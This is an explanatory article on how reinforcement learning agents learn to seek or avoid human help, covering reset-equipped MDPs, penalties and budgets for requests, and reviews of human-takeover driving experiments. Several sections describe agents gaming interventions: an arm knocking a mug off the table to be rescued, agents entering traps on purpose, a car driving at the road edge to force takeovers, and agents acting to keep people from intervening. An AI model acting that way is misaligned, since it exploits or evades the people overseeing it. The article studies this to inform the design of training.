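# Why Learning Agents Seek or Avoid Human Intervention

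## What help can a learning agent get from people, and how does help change what it learns?

A robot arm practising alone can knock the object it is learning to handle off the table. The arm cannot reach the floor, so it makes no further progress until somebody puts the object back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce a general problem with learning by trial and error. Sooner or later the agent, meaning the program or machine that is choosing its own actions, gets into a situation it cannot get out of, and a person has to step in. An intervention is any act by which a person changes what a learning agent does or where it is, such as putting the object back, grabbing the controls, correcting a movement or pressing a stop button.

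The agent also learns from the interventions themselves. If getting help leads to more reward than carrying on alone, the agent can learn to get into trouble more often than necessary, or to call people when it doesn't need help. If help reduces its reward, it can learn to stay stuck and never call. Which of these happens also depends on how the agent learns from reward.

### Learning from reward

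Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (where the gripper is, where the mug is), picks an action (move the gripper a little to the left) and receives a number, the reward. The surroundings then change to a new state, and the next step begins. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. People write the reward function, which determines the reward, beforehand. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a simulated gripper that has to carry a mug to a coaster receives a reward of 1 whenever the mug is at its target and 0 otherwise. The states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another together make up a Markov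 decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A reward now counts for more than the same reward later. The agent's score from a given step onward, its return, is

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, works through an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. Discounting also amounts to assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. The choice of γ matters a good deal for help. A rescue usually pays off only later, once the agent is back at work, and an agent with γ = 0, which counts nothing but the immediate reward, gains nothing from it.

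The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. An agent starts out ignorant of these numbers and estimates them from experience, one correction at a time. Such a correction is a backup. When action a in state s has brought reward r and a new state s′, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action available in s′. Credit therefore travels backward. The first time the mug reaches the coaster, only the last movement gains value; on later attempts the movement before it gains some too, and so on back to the start. Losses travel the same way. With the mug on the floor every reward is 0 for ever, so the value of that state is 0, and a backup passes the zero on to the push that sent the mug over the edge.

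Which action a′ is depends on whether learning is on-policy or off-policy. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, learning normally backs up the value of the action the policy actually selected, which is on-policy learning. Off-policy learning backs up the value of a different action, typically the best one. The two differ because agents explore, sometimes trying actions that do not look best in order to learn about them. Suppose the mug stands near the edge, pulling it inward has a value of 0.9, pushing it outward has a value of 0, and exploration makes the agent push outward one time in ten. Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, always backs up 0.9. Sarsa, its on-policy counterpart, backs up 0.9 nine times in ten and 0 the tenth time, for an average of 0.81 (all before discounting). Sarsa therefore learns a lower value than Q-learning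 for having the mug near the edge.

*Temporal Second Difference Traces* (2011) describes a drawback of off-policy learning, which is that the agent may choose actions that are too risky for the way it explores, because its estimates leave out its own exploration. But its policy moves more directly toward the best policy, however it explores. Off-policy methods can also learn from behaviour that the current policy did not produce, including a person's.

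### Traps, and practice without resets

A trap is a state from which the agent cannot get back to useful states without outside help. Xie and colleagues define it by reachability: a state is reversible if the agent can reach it from the starting states and return, and every other state is irreversible. A trapped agent may still be able to move. In one of their simulated mazes, the agent can fall into a trench and wander along it but cannot climb out. In another task, a running robot becomes trapped when it flips onto its back.

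Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, points out that reachability alone is a little too strict as a test of whether an environment is recoverable. For example, nobody can unmix the cream from a cup of coffee, but this isn't a problem. Dai calls an environment irrecoverable only if its disconnected parts differ in the best long-run reward they offer. This definition is the one that matters for help, since an agent gains nothing when a person moves it somewhere just as good.

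Most research avoids the difficulty with resets, interventions that return the agent and its surroundings to a starting state. In episodic training, a reset follows each short attempt, or episode. Sharma and colleagues put the usual interval at 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. Resets take no effort in a simulator, but on a physical robot someone or something has to carry them out. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) reports that laboratories have used manual resets by people, scripted movements, a second robot, and purpose-built mechanical devices.

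In autonomous training, resets are rare. Sharma and colleagues suggest one every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, so that a person has to intervene only every few hours or days. In their model, each step has a small probability ε of resetting the agent to a starting state, whatever the agent is doing, so interventions occur every 1/ε steps on average.

Rare resets make learning harder even where there are no traps. The same researchers trained a widely used algorithm, soft actor-critic, on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a swimming fish. Performance dropped sharply when they increased the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. For the cheetah, the cause was that each of the algorithm's value estimates depends on the next, in a sequence that can run to 100,000 steps. Breaking the sequence every 1,000 steps largely fixed the problem. This did not help the fish, which has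 to reach a target and then undo each success before it can practise again. On a harder task, fitting a peg into a hole, an agent with a reset every 200 steps ended with a perfect score of 1.00, while none of the four methods with a reset only every 100,000 steps scored above 0.02. These results come from 2021 simulations with the algorithms of the time, but they agree with *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which reports that removing resets had led to failure on challenging tasks.

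### Who starts an intervention

Who or what starts an intervention determines whether the agent can affect how often interventions happen. In most episodic training, a timer triggers resets regardless of what the agent does, so the agent cannot learn to provoke or prevent them.

An agent that can request help doesn't need a person to monitor its training constantly for problems, such as a robot arm losing its object. Xie and colleagues' system, PAINT, requests a reset when a learned classifier labels the current state irreversible.

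A person watching the agent can intervene before damage happens, either by stopping it or by taking over, which means replacing the agent's actions with their own for a while. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes it as common practice for people to attach negative rewards to dangerous states and to step in when the agent is about to do something dangerous. The agent doesn't ask for these interventions, but its behaviour affects how often they happen. An arm that keeps sliding its mug toward the edge of the table will cause more takeovers than one that works in the middle.

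An automatic filter can replace the person watching the agent. It checks each action before the agent carries it out and, if the action looks unsafe, hands control to a backup policy. Researchers call this shielding. People can write the filter's rules by hand, but Eysenbach and colleagues note that such rules quickly accumulate exceptions (a robot should avoid hitting itself, except when it claps). Their system instead learns a second policy that undoes the task, and it blocks actions that this policy would probably fail to undo. Sharma and colleagues sketch a combined scheme for environments with traps, in which the agent can ask for help and the environment can also impose it when it detects that the agent has reached a known irreversible state.

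### How help enters learning

Help can affect learning through the reward, because the designer may subtract a penalty whenever the agent requests or triggers an intervention. Dai keeps this penalty apart from the task reward, in a separate reward function that gives −1 for each reset and 0 otherwise, so that one can study how the two trade off. Sharma and colleagues use a budget instead. Each intervention uses up part of it, and training ends when it runs out. Backups carry the penalty to the actions that led up to the request, so a robot arm penalized for every rescue learns a lower value both for asking and for the clumsy push that made asking necessary. The designer usually wants the second effect much more than the first.

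Even when an intervention carries no penalty, it moves the agent to another state, which may be worth more or less. A rescue takes the arm from a state worth 0 to a starting state from which it can earn reward again. The same reset during a good attempt throws away the progress. A stop that ends the episode cuts off all later reward, because the return after that point is 0 by definition. This lowers the agent's return if the later rewards would have been positive overall and raises it if they would have been negative. Sharma and colleagues include a walking robot whose reward is mostly a penalty for its distance from the goal, and an agent with a reward like that would get a higher return if somebody ended a bad episode early.

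Interventions also change what data the agent learns from. Sharma and colleagues found that frequent resets kept agents near the start and the goal. Without frequent resets, the gripper drifted into the corners of the table and the walking robot strayed far from its goals. However, training with rare resets made the mug-moving policies more robust to new starting positions. When the researchers started the finished policies from positions all over the table instead of the usual ones, the score of the policy trained with frequent resets fell by 37.4%, while the scores of two policies trained with rare resets fell by 2% and 14.3%. A takeover supplies the person's own actions as data, which an off-policy learner can use. A filter removes data, since the agent never experiences the consequences of a blocked action. An agent waiting for a rescue collects no data, which Eysenbach and colleagues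 regard as the real bottleneck in many physical tasks.

### What "incentive" means

Penalties for receiving help, and the changes of state that help causes, can give an agent an incentive to get more help or less. An agent has such an incentive when a policy that receives more help, or less, scores higher on the objective that training maximises, so training tends to favour that policy. This does not imply a conscious wish. Whether training finds the policy depends on exploration and on the kind of backup. Data can also shift behaviour without any incentive. For example, a robot arm may handle the edge of the table badly because a filter has always kept it away from there.

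Sharma and colleagues use the word in this sense when they discuss a robot that learns to close a door. The robot receives reward while the door is shut, so it has no incentive to open the door and practise closing it again. In their simulation, an agent with no special provision for practice averaged 0.373 reward per step during training, compared with 0.329 for a method that alternated between closing the door and reopening it. But when they tested the final policies from the usual starting position, the first agent scored 0.00 and the alternating method scored 1.00.

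Suppose a person opened the door whenever the robot closed it. Each visit would interrupt a steady stream of reward, so if the robot had any action that kept the person away, a policy that used it would score higher. Such behaviour is intervention-avoiding, meaning that it makes interventions rarer than the person wants because they lower the agent's return. Intervention-seeking behaviour makes them more frequent than the person wants because they raise the return. An arm that regularly drops its mug because the person always puts it back closer to the coaster is intervention-seeking, whereas one that calls for help once its mug is on the floor is not.

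### A request as an action

The formal version of a request takes little machinery. Dai starts from an ordinary MDP, singles out an initial state s₀ and adds one action, RESET, which the agent can take anywhere. It leads to the initial state with certainty and pays nothing:

P(next state = s₀ | s, RESET) = 1 and r(s, RESET) = 0, for every state s.

The result is a reset-equipped MDP. With discounting, the value of a request is then

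Q(s, RESET) = γ V(s₀),

where V(s₀) is the value of the initial state, and a charge of c for help turns this into −c + γ V(s₀). Neither expression depends on s. Asking is worth exactly as much with the mug on the floor as with the mug a centimetre from the coaster, and only the value of the other available actions differs. Xie and colleagues use nearly the same construction, except that their reset draws the new state at random from the possible starting states.

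Adding RESET can change which policy is best. Dai observes that if access to RESET raises the highest average reward an agent can obtain from the initial state, every optimal policy must sometimes reset. For example, a machine may produce more over a year if it stops occasionally for servicing. Dai excludes such cases when the aim is safe training, because the deployed policy will have no reset action, and assumes that the best policy without RESET does as well as the best policy with it. Under that assumption, a perfect agent never resets, so the number of resets during learning is a fair measure of an agent's mistakes. Xie and colleagues similarly assume that the best policy never leaves the states connected with the start. A robot that cracks eggs into a bowl would violate their assumption, because each success uses up an egg and someone has to bring the next one.

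## At what price does it pay an agent to ask for help?

Suppose that an agent already knows every value it needs and has nothing left to learn. If a rescue leaves it in state r and the charge for help is c, it pays to ask in state s when

γV(r) − c > V(s),

where V(s) is the value of s without help. Strictly, this has to mean the value of not asking now, because the agent may do better by asking later. Take a state that pays 5 once and then drops the agent into a trap worth nothing. If a request is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, asking at once brings 10, while collecting the 5 and asking one step later brings 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. In a state that pays the same amount at every step, waiting is never better than both asking now and never asking, so V(s) can simply be the value of carrying on alone.

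In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive a version of this rule for tasks that end in success (a reward of 1) or failure (0). They write the value of a state as the discounted expected success minus the charge times the discounted expected number of requests. Asking is worthwhile when it raises expected success by more than the charge times the number of requests it adds. Asking once can add more than one request if the agent soon needs help again.

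A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent's own prospects look poor. In *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020), a Q-learning agent hands its turn to an expert whenever the estimated value of its best action is below a fixed number. This rule matches the one above if a request is worth the same everywhere, but otherwise it can go wrong. Min and colleagues tested both rules on a small language model that runs household errands in a text simulation and can call in a stronger model (not a person) to choose its next action. Calling for help whenever the estimated chance of success was low completed 42.5% of the harder tasks with 1.0 calls per task, while calling at random steps completed 47.5% with 1.1. The simpler rule did poorly because each call improved the situation only briefly, and the estimate soon fell back below the cut-off after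 the small model took over again. The rule that weighs success against requests completed 62.5% with 1.0 calls. There were only 40 test tasks, so the simpler rule completed just two fewer than random calling, but eight fewer than the rule that weighs success against requests.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The discount factor is 0.9. An ordinary state gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there, so its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A rescue moves the agent to a better region that it cannot reach by itself, where the reward is 2 per step and the value is 20. A trap gives a reward of 0 forever. Asking for help has a value of 0.9 × 20 − c = 18 − c in every state, where c is the penalty for asking.

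An agent in the barren trap asks for help at any charge c below 18, while an agent in the ordinary state asks only when c is below 8, because 18 − c is then more than 10. The person wants the trapped agent to ask and the ordinary one not to, which happens at charges between 8 and 18. At lower charges, the ordinary agent also calls a person, just to be moved to the better region, which is intervention-seeking. At higher charges, the trapped agent stays where it is.

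The agent can also be in two other states. In the first, it is lost but not trapped, and can get back to the ordinary state by itself in ten steps without reward, so this state's value is 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.5. The second is a trap where the agent still gets a reward of 0.9 per step, so its value is 9. A robot wedged behind a table leg might be in this second state if it is rewarded for being close to a target and is stuck near it.

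| State | Value without help | Asks at charges below | Should it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 8 | No |
| Lost, ten steps away | 3.5 | 14.5 | No |
| Barren trap | 0 | 18 | Yes |
| Trap that still pays | 9 | 9 | Yes |

The charge has to be at least 14.5 to keep the lost agent from asking, but below 9 to get the agent in the paying trap to ask, so no single charge does both. Adding only one of these states would avoid the conflict, but it would still narrow the range of charges that work, to 14.5–18 with the lost agent or 8–9 with the paying trap.

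### When a single charge can work

If a rescue always leads to the same state r, the agent will ask for help in every trap and nowhere else only when the charge is at least γV(r) minus the value of the worst state in which it should not ask, and less than γV(r) minus the value of the best trap. Such a charge exists only if every trap is worth less to the agent than every state in which it should carry on, including the states from which it has a long way back. The width of the range is the difference in value between the best trap and the worst of the other states. When the range is narrow, a small error in anyone's estimate of these values is enough to produce the wrong behaviour.

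This condition does not depend on where the rescue leaves the agent, but the charges needed do. If the person returns the agent to the ordinary state instead of the better region, a request is worth 9 − c. The ordinary agent then never asks, even for free, and the lost one stops asking at a charge of about 5.5. The agent in the barren trap still asks at charges up to 9. The agent in the paying trap gains nothing from a rescue, so it doesn't ask at any charge and would accept help only if rewarded for it. If the rescue leads to different places from different states, the gain from a rescue, γV(r) − V(s), has to be larger in every trap than in every other state.

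The condition also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999 in the four-state example, the ordinary state is worth 1,000, the lost state 990 and the paying trap 900. The lost agent is now better off than the trapped one, because a patient agent loses less from ten steps without reward than from earning 0.9 a step instead of 1 indefinitely. Charges between about 1,008 and 1,098 work. More generally, a patient enough agent values any trap with a lower long-run reward below any state from which it can get back. Dai also uses long-run reward to define an irrecoverable environment.

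Patient agents are hard to train, though. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained four common algorithms on simulated robot tasks that never end, using discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999. When a humanoid robot had to run and was returned to the start whenever it was about to fall, the higher factor reduced the algorithms' advantage over random behaviour by 42% to 75%.

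The example also assumes that the agent knows whether it is stuck, but often it has to find out. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that is missing a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. The agent can search old records or ask the manager, who is available in half of all periods. In the paper's numerical example, the answer is in the records with probability 0.6, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so the value of carrying on alone falls until asking is the better choice. A higher charge for asking makes the agent search more before it asks. If a period of delay costs 1 and a search costs 0.1, the agent asks at once when the charge is 1.5 or less, after one failed search when it is 3, after three when it is 8, and after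 six when it is 60.

### Getting trapped on purpose

Helping only trapped agents does not fully solve the problem, because an ordinary agent can step into a trap and ask from there. In the example, if that step earns no reward, the plan is worth 0.9 × (18 − c), which is more than 10 when the charge c is below about 6.9. Refusing requests from outside traps therefore only lowers the threshold below which the ordinary agent gets itself moved, from a charge of 8 to about 6.9. The threshold falls further when traps are farther away. If the nearest trap is five unrewarded steps away, entering it on purpose is worthwhile only below a charge of about 1.1, and if it is six or more steps away, doing so is never worthwhile.

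Helping only trapped agents solves the four-state example in some cases. At a charge of 8, asking for help is worth 10 from either kind of trap, so the trapped agents ask. The ordinary agent stays put because it would lose a step by falling in. But a trap with help available is now worth as much as the ordinary state, so the lost agent will head for whichever is closer. It will go to a trap if one is fewer than ten steps away.

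Whether this is a fault depends on where the charge comes from. Suppose a rescue really costs the person 5 and the reward covers everything else they care about. The ordinary agent that falls in on purpose then ends up with 11.7 after the person's costs, instead of 10. The only objection is to the detour, since asking directly would have been worth 13. The behaviour is a problem when the charge is lower than the real cost, when the fall does damage that the reward leaves out, or when the agent will have to work without help after training, as in Dai's setting.

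In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan and colleagues argue that a robot that learns when to fall and go back to the start may do better overall than one that always tries to avoid falling. They trained simulated robots in two ways. In one, the agent's return counted rewards only up to the next reset. In the other, it also counted rewards after the reset, with a penalty of 10 for each reset. Agents trained the second way usually earned more and fell more often. With soft actor-critic, the humanoid trained this way earned 8.01 per step and fell 163.5 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 6.16 per step and 1.4 falls when its return stopped at a reset. The penalties for the extra falls came to only about 0.16 per step.

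However, most of the gain did not come from the falls. When the researchers trained the same humanoid with penalties of 1 and 100, its falls dropped from 215.3 to 2.2, while its reward per step before penalties barely changed (7.64 and 7.61). The agent had been falling because the penalty was low. In some cases a higher penalty even went with higher reward. For example, a four-legged robot trained with the PPO algorithm went from 2.34 to 4.08 per step. This could not happen to an agent that knew all values, because a policy with more reward and fewer resets would already have been the best one at the lower penalty. The penalty evidently also affects how well training works, and Wan and colleagues conclude that it needs tuning like any other training setting.

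### Charges and budgets

Instead of charging for requests, a person can limit their number. Give the agent n free requests and write Vₙ for the value of a state when n of them are left. Asking uses one up, so it pays when γVₙ₋₁(r) is greater than Vₙ(s). This is the original asking rule with a charge of

γ[Vₙ(r) − Vₙ₋₁(r)],

which is the discounted value of the request the agent gives up. A budget therefore works like a charge that the agent sets for itself, according to how much it expects to need help later. In the constructed example, nothing can go wrong in the better region, so a spare request is worth nothing there and this internal charge is zero. An ordinary agent with one free request uses it straight away. A budget limits how much of the person's time the agent can take up, but it saves requests for traps only if the agent expects to meet more traps.

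Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, build both a limit on requests and a penalty for each request into an agent that can ask an adviser of unknown quality which action to take. The limit is a counter in the agent's state that goes down with every request. They tested a penalty of 1 per request in a task where a rover searches for valuable rocks. Agents that started out unsure of the adviser, and could learn about it from its suggestions, never asked, even when the adviser was nearly perfect. An agent that assumed the adviser was good earned a reward of 11.8 per trial with the best adviser, against 10.2 without advice, but only 3.2 when the advice was random. Not asking was reasonable given what the unsure agents believed, but it kept them from getting the experience that would have shown them the advice was worth having.

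A charge can also be set to meet a budget for help requests. Min and colleagues recorded what happened when their small model got help at random moments, and used this data to predict how many requests the agent would make at a given charge. They then adjusted the charge until the prediction matched the budget, which took minutes of computation and no further help. In the harder tasks, the prediction was accurate at a high charge (0.4 requests per task, both predicted and observed), but at a low charge the agent made twice as many requests as predicted (2.2 per task instead of 1.1). This method also meets the budget only on average, so the agent can still ask many times during one difficult task.

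Some rates of asking can't be produced by any fixed penalty per request. In the constructed example, an ordinary agent always asks at a penalty of 7.9 and never at 8.1. If the person has time for half of such requests, the agent would have to choose at random, and a penalty alone gives it no reason to pick the right odds. Dai shows that this is a general feature of trading off resets against reward, where some of the best compromises are available only to policies that choose their actions partly at random.

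Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) combine the two methods in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They use a penalty of 0.05 per request, a fixed budget and a waiting period after each request, and their agent asks only when its progress has stalled or reversed. A simulated arm trained this way learned to pick up a cube every time, with about half as many requests as an arm that asked at every step. An arm that asked at random did equally well with slightly fewer requests (0.63 per success, compared with 0.66). The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the task, where help is about equally useful at most moments. A task like this can't show whether the timing rule works.

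### Charges that vary by state

If one charge can't separate the traps from the other states, the person can set different charges in different states. In the four-state example, a charge of 8 in the traps and 15 everywhere else gives the right behaviour, again provided that no trap is close to the lost agent. The charge in the traps can't be much lower, because below 6.9 the ordinary agent starts falling into them on purpose. The person could even set the charge in each state to exactly what the agent gains from a rescue there, so that it has no reason either to ask or to avoid asking. This idea comes up again in the formal models of shutdown.

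Varying the charge for help by state requires knowing which states deserve which charge. In *PACT* (2026), a household robot learns when to ask its user a question, and its reward during training depends on whether the question was needed. The robot gets 1 for correctly carrying on without asking and 1 minus a charge c for asking a needed question. It loses 1 for failing to ask a needed question and only c for asking an unnecessary one. If the robot thinks a question is needed with probability p, then, counting only the immediate reward, asking is worth p − c and not asking is worth 1 − 2p, so it should ask when p is greater than (1 + c)/3. With a charge of 0.2, this means asking whenever the probability is above 40%. The robot may therefore ask even when a question is probably unnecessary, because the penalty for missing a needed question is much larger than the charge for an unnecessary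 one. The robot also has a daily limit on questions, which applies when it chooses its actions and is not part of the reward.

The reward in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) depends on how the help turns out. A robot exploring an area loses reward for alerts that are unnecessary or have no effect, and gains reward when a person intervenes in time to improve its progress. The reward therefore accounts for some people being better at helping than others, but the robot also loses reward for a sensible request if the operator handles it badly.

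The right charge for asking may depend on factors outside the agent's task. Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other useful work to do should sometimes ask earlier, since it can keep working while it waits for an answer. In one of their examples, with one extra unit of work, the probability that the person has to answer a question rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and this is still the best course overall.

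Several agents may also share one person. In another of their examples, agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. If these are the only two agents, the person should answer A first. If a third agent can get its answer only from the person, B should go first, so that A can use the time to search and perhaps not need the person at all. The best order for A and B therefore depends on the other agents, and Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task separately always picks the right question. Their method adds a charge for the delay that each pair of agents causes the other. When neither agent can do anything but wait, this charge is the cost per period of delaying the less urgent task, multiplied by the average wait for the person. For tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who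 is available half the time, it comes to 2. In 864 simulated cases with three or four agents, the method's average cost was between 18% and 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. In these simulations, the system knows how likely each search is to succeed, and the person's answers are always correct.

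## Do agents learn to provoke human intervention?

An agent in training estimates the value of help from its own experience, which includes whatever the person did. It can therefore learn that its own mistakes benefit it. The clearest reported case comes from simulated driving, where an agent that was not penalized for takeovers learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. However, that result rests on a single run, and it may have a simpler explanation, which is that the agent never learned the edge is dangerous because a person always intervened.

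### How credit flows back through a rescue

Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of 1 for bringing a mug to a coaster, which ends the attempt, and the discount factor is 0.9 (all the numbers are invented). The mug is near the edge of the table, ten steps from the coaster, so carrying it there is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Pushing it over the edge is worth 0 if nobody helps.

Now a person stands nearby and puts every fallen mug back on the table, two steps from the coaster. One day the arm knocks the mug off by accident. It soon learns to finish from the new position, which is therefore worth 0.9. The next backup passes this value to the state where the mug is on the floor. The arm only has to wait one step there, so that state is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One more backup gives the push that knocked the mug off a value of 0.73, almost twice the value of carrying it. From then on, training favours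 the push, and in that sense the arm pushes the mug off on purpose.

All of these backups are correct, because pushing the mug off the table is the quicker way to the coaster while this person is in the room. But the arm has learned the value of the arm and the person working together, so the push is worth 0 again if the person later leaves. A penalty of more than 0.34 on the push would remove the arm's reason to make it. Putting the mug back in its old place near the edge would also remove that reason, because the push would then be worth only 0.9² × 0.39, or 0.31.

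When a person takes over, what the agent learns depends on whether the learner records the agent's action or the person's. Suppose the agent chooses to steer right, off the road, but the person steers left and keeps the car in its lane. If the learner stores "right" with the good outcome, the value update credits steering right with the result of the person's correction. If it stores "left", the value of steering right doesn't change. But the steps that brought the car to the edge of the road can still gain value, because the drive went well from there.

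How much these earlier steps gain depends on which next action the backup uses. If it uses the person's action, the earlier steps get the full benefit of the person's skill. If it uses the action the agent would have chosen, it requires the value of an action the person prevented. The agent has no experience of taking that action there, so a neural network has to estimate its value from similar actions, including the person's.

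### An agent that drove at the edge of the road

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used a system called HACO to train a driving agent while a person watched and could intervene. The agent controlled a car's steering, acceleration and brakes in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates its own road layouts, and had to reach a destination past other vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles. In each experiment, one person kept their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle beside it to take over. A training run lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for just over a quarter of the steps. The researchers trained the agent on 50 road scenes, then tested it without the person on 50 others.

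HACO's agent gets no reward from the simulator. Instead, it learns a proxy value Q from the takeovers. Whenever the person replaces the agent's action aₙ with their own action aₕ, training reduces the difference

Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ),

which lowers the value of the rejected action and raises the value of the person's. Backups then spread these values to earlier steps. They work as usual, except that there is no reward in them:

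Q(s, a) moves toward γ Q(s′, a′), plus a bonus for keeping the agent's actions varied.

Here a is the action the car carried out, whoever chose it, and a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Apart from the bonus, takeovers are the only source of value.

Li and colleagues point out that Q therefore describes the mixture of agent and person that drives the car during training. An agent that maximises only Q may do badly alone. They argue that it can learn to abuse the person's help by driving off the road whenever it is near the edge, which forces the person to take over and demonstrate.

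To prevent this, HACO learns a second value, Q_int, which is the total charge for takeovers that the agent can expect from now on, with later charges discounted. The agent's policy maximises the proxy value and the bonus minus Q_int. The charge for a takeover is

C = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the agent's action and the person's, with each action drawn as an arrow whose components are the amounts of steering and acceleration. The charge is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Their lengths don't matter, so an agent that brakes gently where the person brakes hard pays nothing, as long as neither of them steers. The agent pays only at the first step of a takeover, since this is the step at which its action made the person step in. A long takeover therefore costs the agent no more than a short one, although it takes more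 of the person's time.

The agent trained with the complete HACO system reached its destination in 83% of episodes when tested alone, averaged over three runs, while the human driver managed 98%. An agent trained with soft actor-critic on a designed reward that penalised collisions reached 82%, but it needed a million steps and caused about 2,770 collisions during training, compared with 30 for HACO. The person took over less and less as HACO's training went on.

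The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. They ran each of these ablations only once because people's time was limited.

Without the penalty for takeovers, the agent drove directly toward the road boundary and never reached a destination. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to make the person take over constantly, which raised its proxy value in training but made it fail when it drove alone.

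With a constant penalty of 1 for each takeover, the agent also never reached a destination, but for the opposite reason. It stayed at its starting point. The paper attributes this to people's reaction times. A person needs a moment to notice a mistake and press the paddle, and by then the agent may already be correcting itself. A constant penalty then punishes the correction as if it were the mistake. The cosine-based penalty is close to 0 here, because the agent and the person are steering the same way.

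The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed the size of the penalty as well as its form. Li and colleagues report only one constant penalty, and a smaller one might have let the car drive. An agent that expects to be penalised for takeovers on the road, and earns no reward for arriving, has good reason to stay still even if every penalty falls on the right action. So a HACO agent may seek intervention when the penalty is 0 and avoid it when the penalty is too high or falls on the wrong actions.

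In a third ablation, the person took over less often and drove for longer each time. The agent then reached its destination in 39.7% of the test episodes.

The drop from 83% to 0% when interventions weren't penalized is unlikely to be an accident of one run, because it is far larger than the variation between the three runs of the complete system (a standard deviation of 4 percentage points). But a single run with a single person can't show how often this training would produce a car that drives at the edge.

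The reason for the car's behaviour is also uncertain. Intervention-seeking happens while the person is present, but Li and colleagues' ablation results cover only how the agents drove alone after training. The published figures don't include how often the agent trained without a penalty for takeovers made the person take over. The learning rule doesn't settle the question either. A takeover raises the value of the person's action in that spot and lowers the value of the agent's, so the agent could learn either a high or a low value for places where takeovers are common. In the complete system, the researchers' maps of the learned values show very low values close to other vehicles.

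### Later driving experiments

The results in *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) appear to confirm those of all three ablations. The system adds a penalty to HACO for disturbing the traffic behind the car. It predicts how the agent's current action will change the average speed of the following vehicles and penalizes sudden changes. The human supervisor had seven years of driving experience, and each ablation again ran once. A third system, PE-RLHF, comes from *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024). The table gives the average test return, followed by the share of test episodes in which the car reached its destination.

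| Change to the system | HACO | HAIM-DRL | PE-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 349.25; 0.83 | 354.34; 0.85 | 391.48; 0.85 |
| No charge for takeovers | 84.77; 0.00 | 82.0; 0.02 | 156.78; 0.32 |
| Charge without the cosine | 23.23; 0.00 | 25.0; 0.02 | 172.15; 0.46 |
| Less frequent takeovers | 220.03; 0.397 | 219.0; 0.397 | 248.36; 0.58 |

The ablation figures for HAIM-DRL are surprisingly close to HACO's. All three returns are within 3 points of HACO's earlier ones, even though a different person supervised a different system and the complete HAIM-DRL system's return had a standard deviation of 11 between runs. The success rate with less frequent takeovers is the same to the third decimal place.

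The two papers also report identical results for CPO, a standard safe-learning method, including the standard deviations, and for the PPO algorithm in a second simulator, CARLA. In HAIM-DRL's tables, neither of these rows has a figure for traffic disturbance, the measure that the paper introduces, although the other learning methods in the same tables have one. This suggests that the rows come from HACO's paper. The three ablations that match HACO's also lack this figure, while the one ablation new to HAIM-DRL, which removes the traffic penalty, has it.

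Huang and colleagues present the ablations as their own experiments, and close agreement between two sets of numbers can't prove where they came from. But it would be wrong to count HAIM-DRL as an independent replication. It also takes its formula for the takeover penalty directly from HACO, so even entirely new runs would test the same design.

PE-RLHF's results are clearly new, although three of HAIM-DRL's four authors also worked on the paper. When the person takes over, the car carries out either the person's action or that of a rule-based driver built from standard traffic models, whichever has the higher estimated value. The agent also starts training with demonstrations by a person. Removing the penalty for takeovers again gave the worst result, but the car still reached its destination in 32% of the test episodes. It drove slowly and collided 3.67 times per episode instead of 0.47.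 The demonstrations and the rule-based driver may explain why it did better than HACO's agent without a penalty, though the researchers did not test this. Replacing or removing the cosine-based penalty also reduced performance less than in HACO, and the car kept moving.

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* explains the result it got without the charge differently from Li and colleagues. In its account, the agent became too dependent on the person and didn't develop its own decision-making skill. This explanation doesn't require the agent to have provoked intervention.

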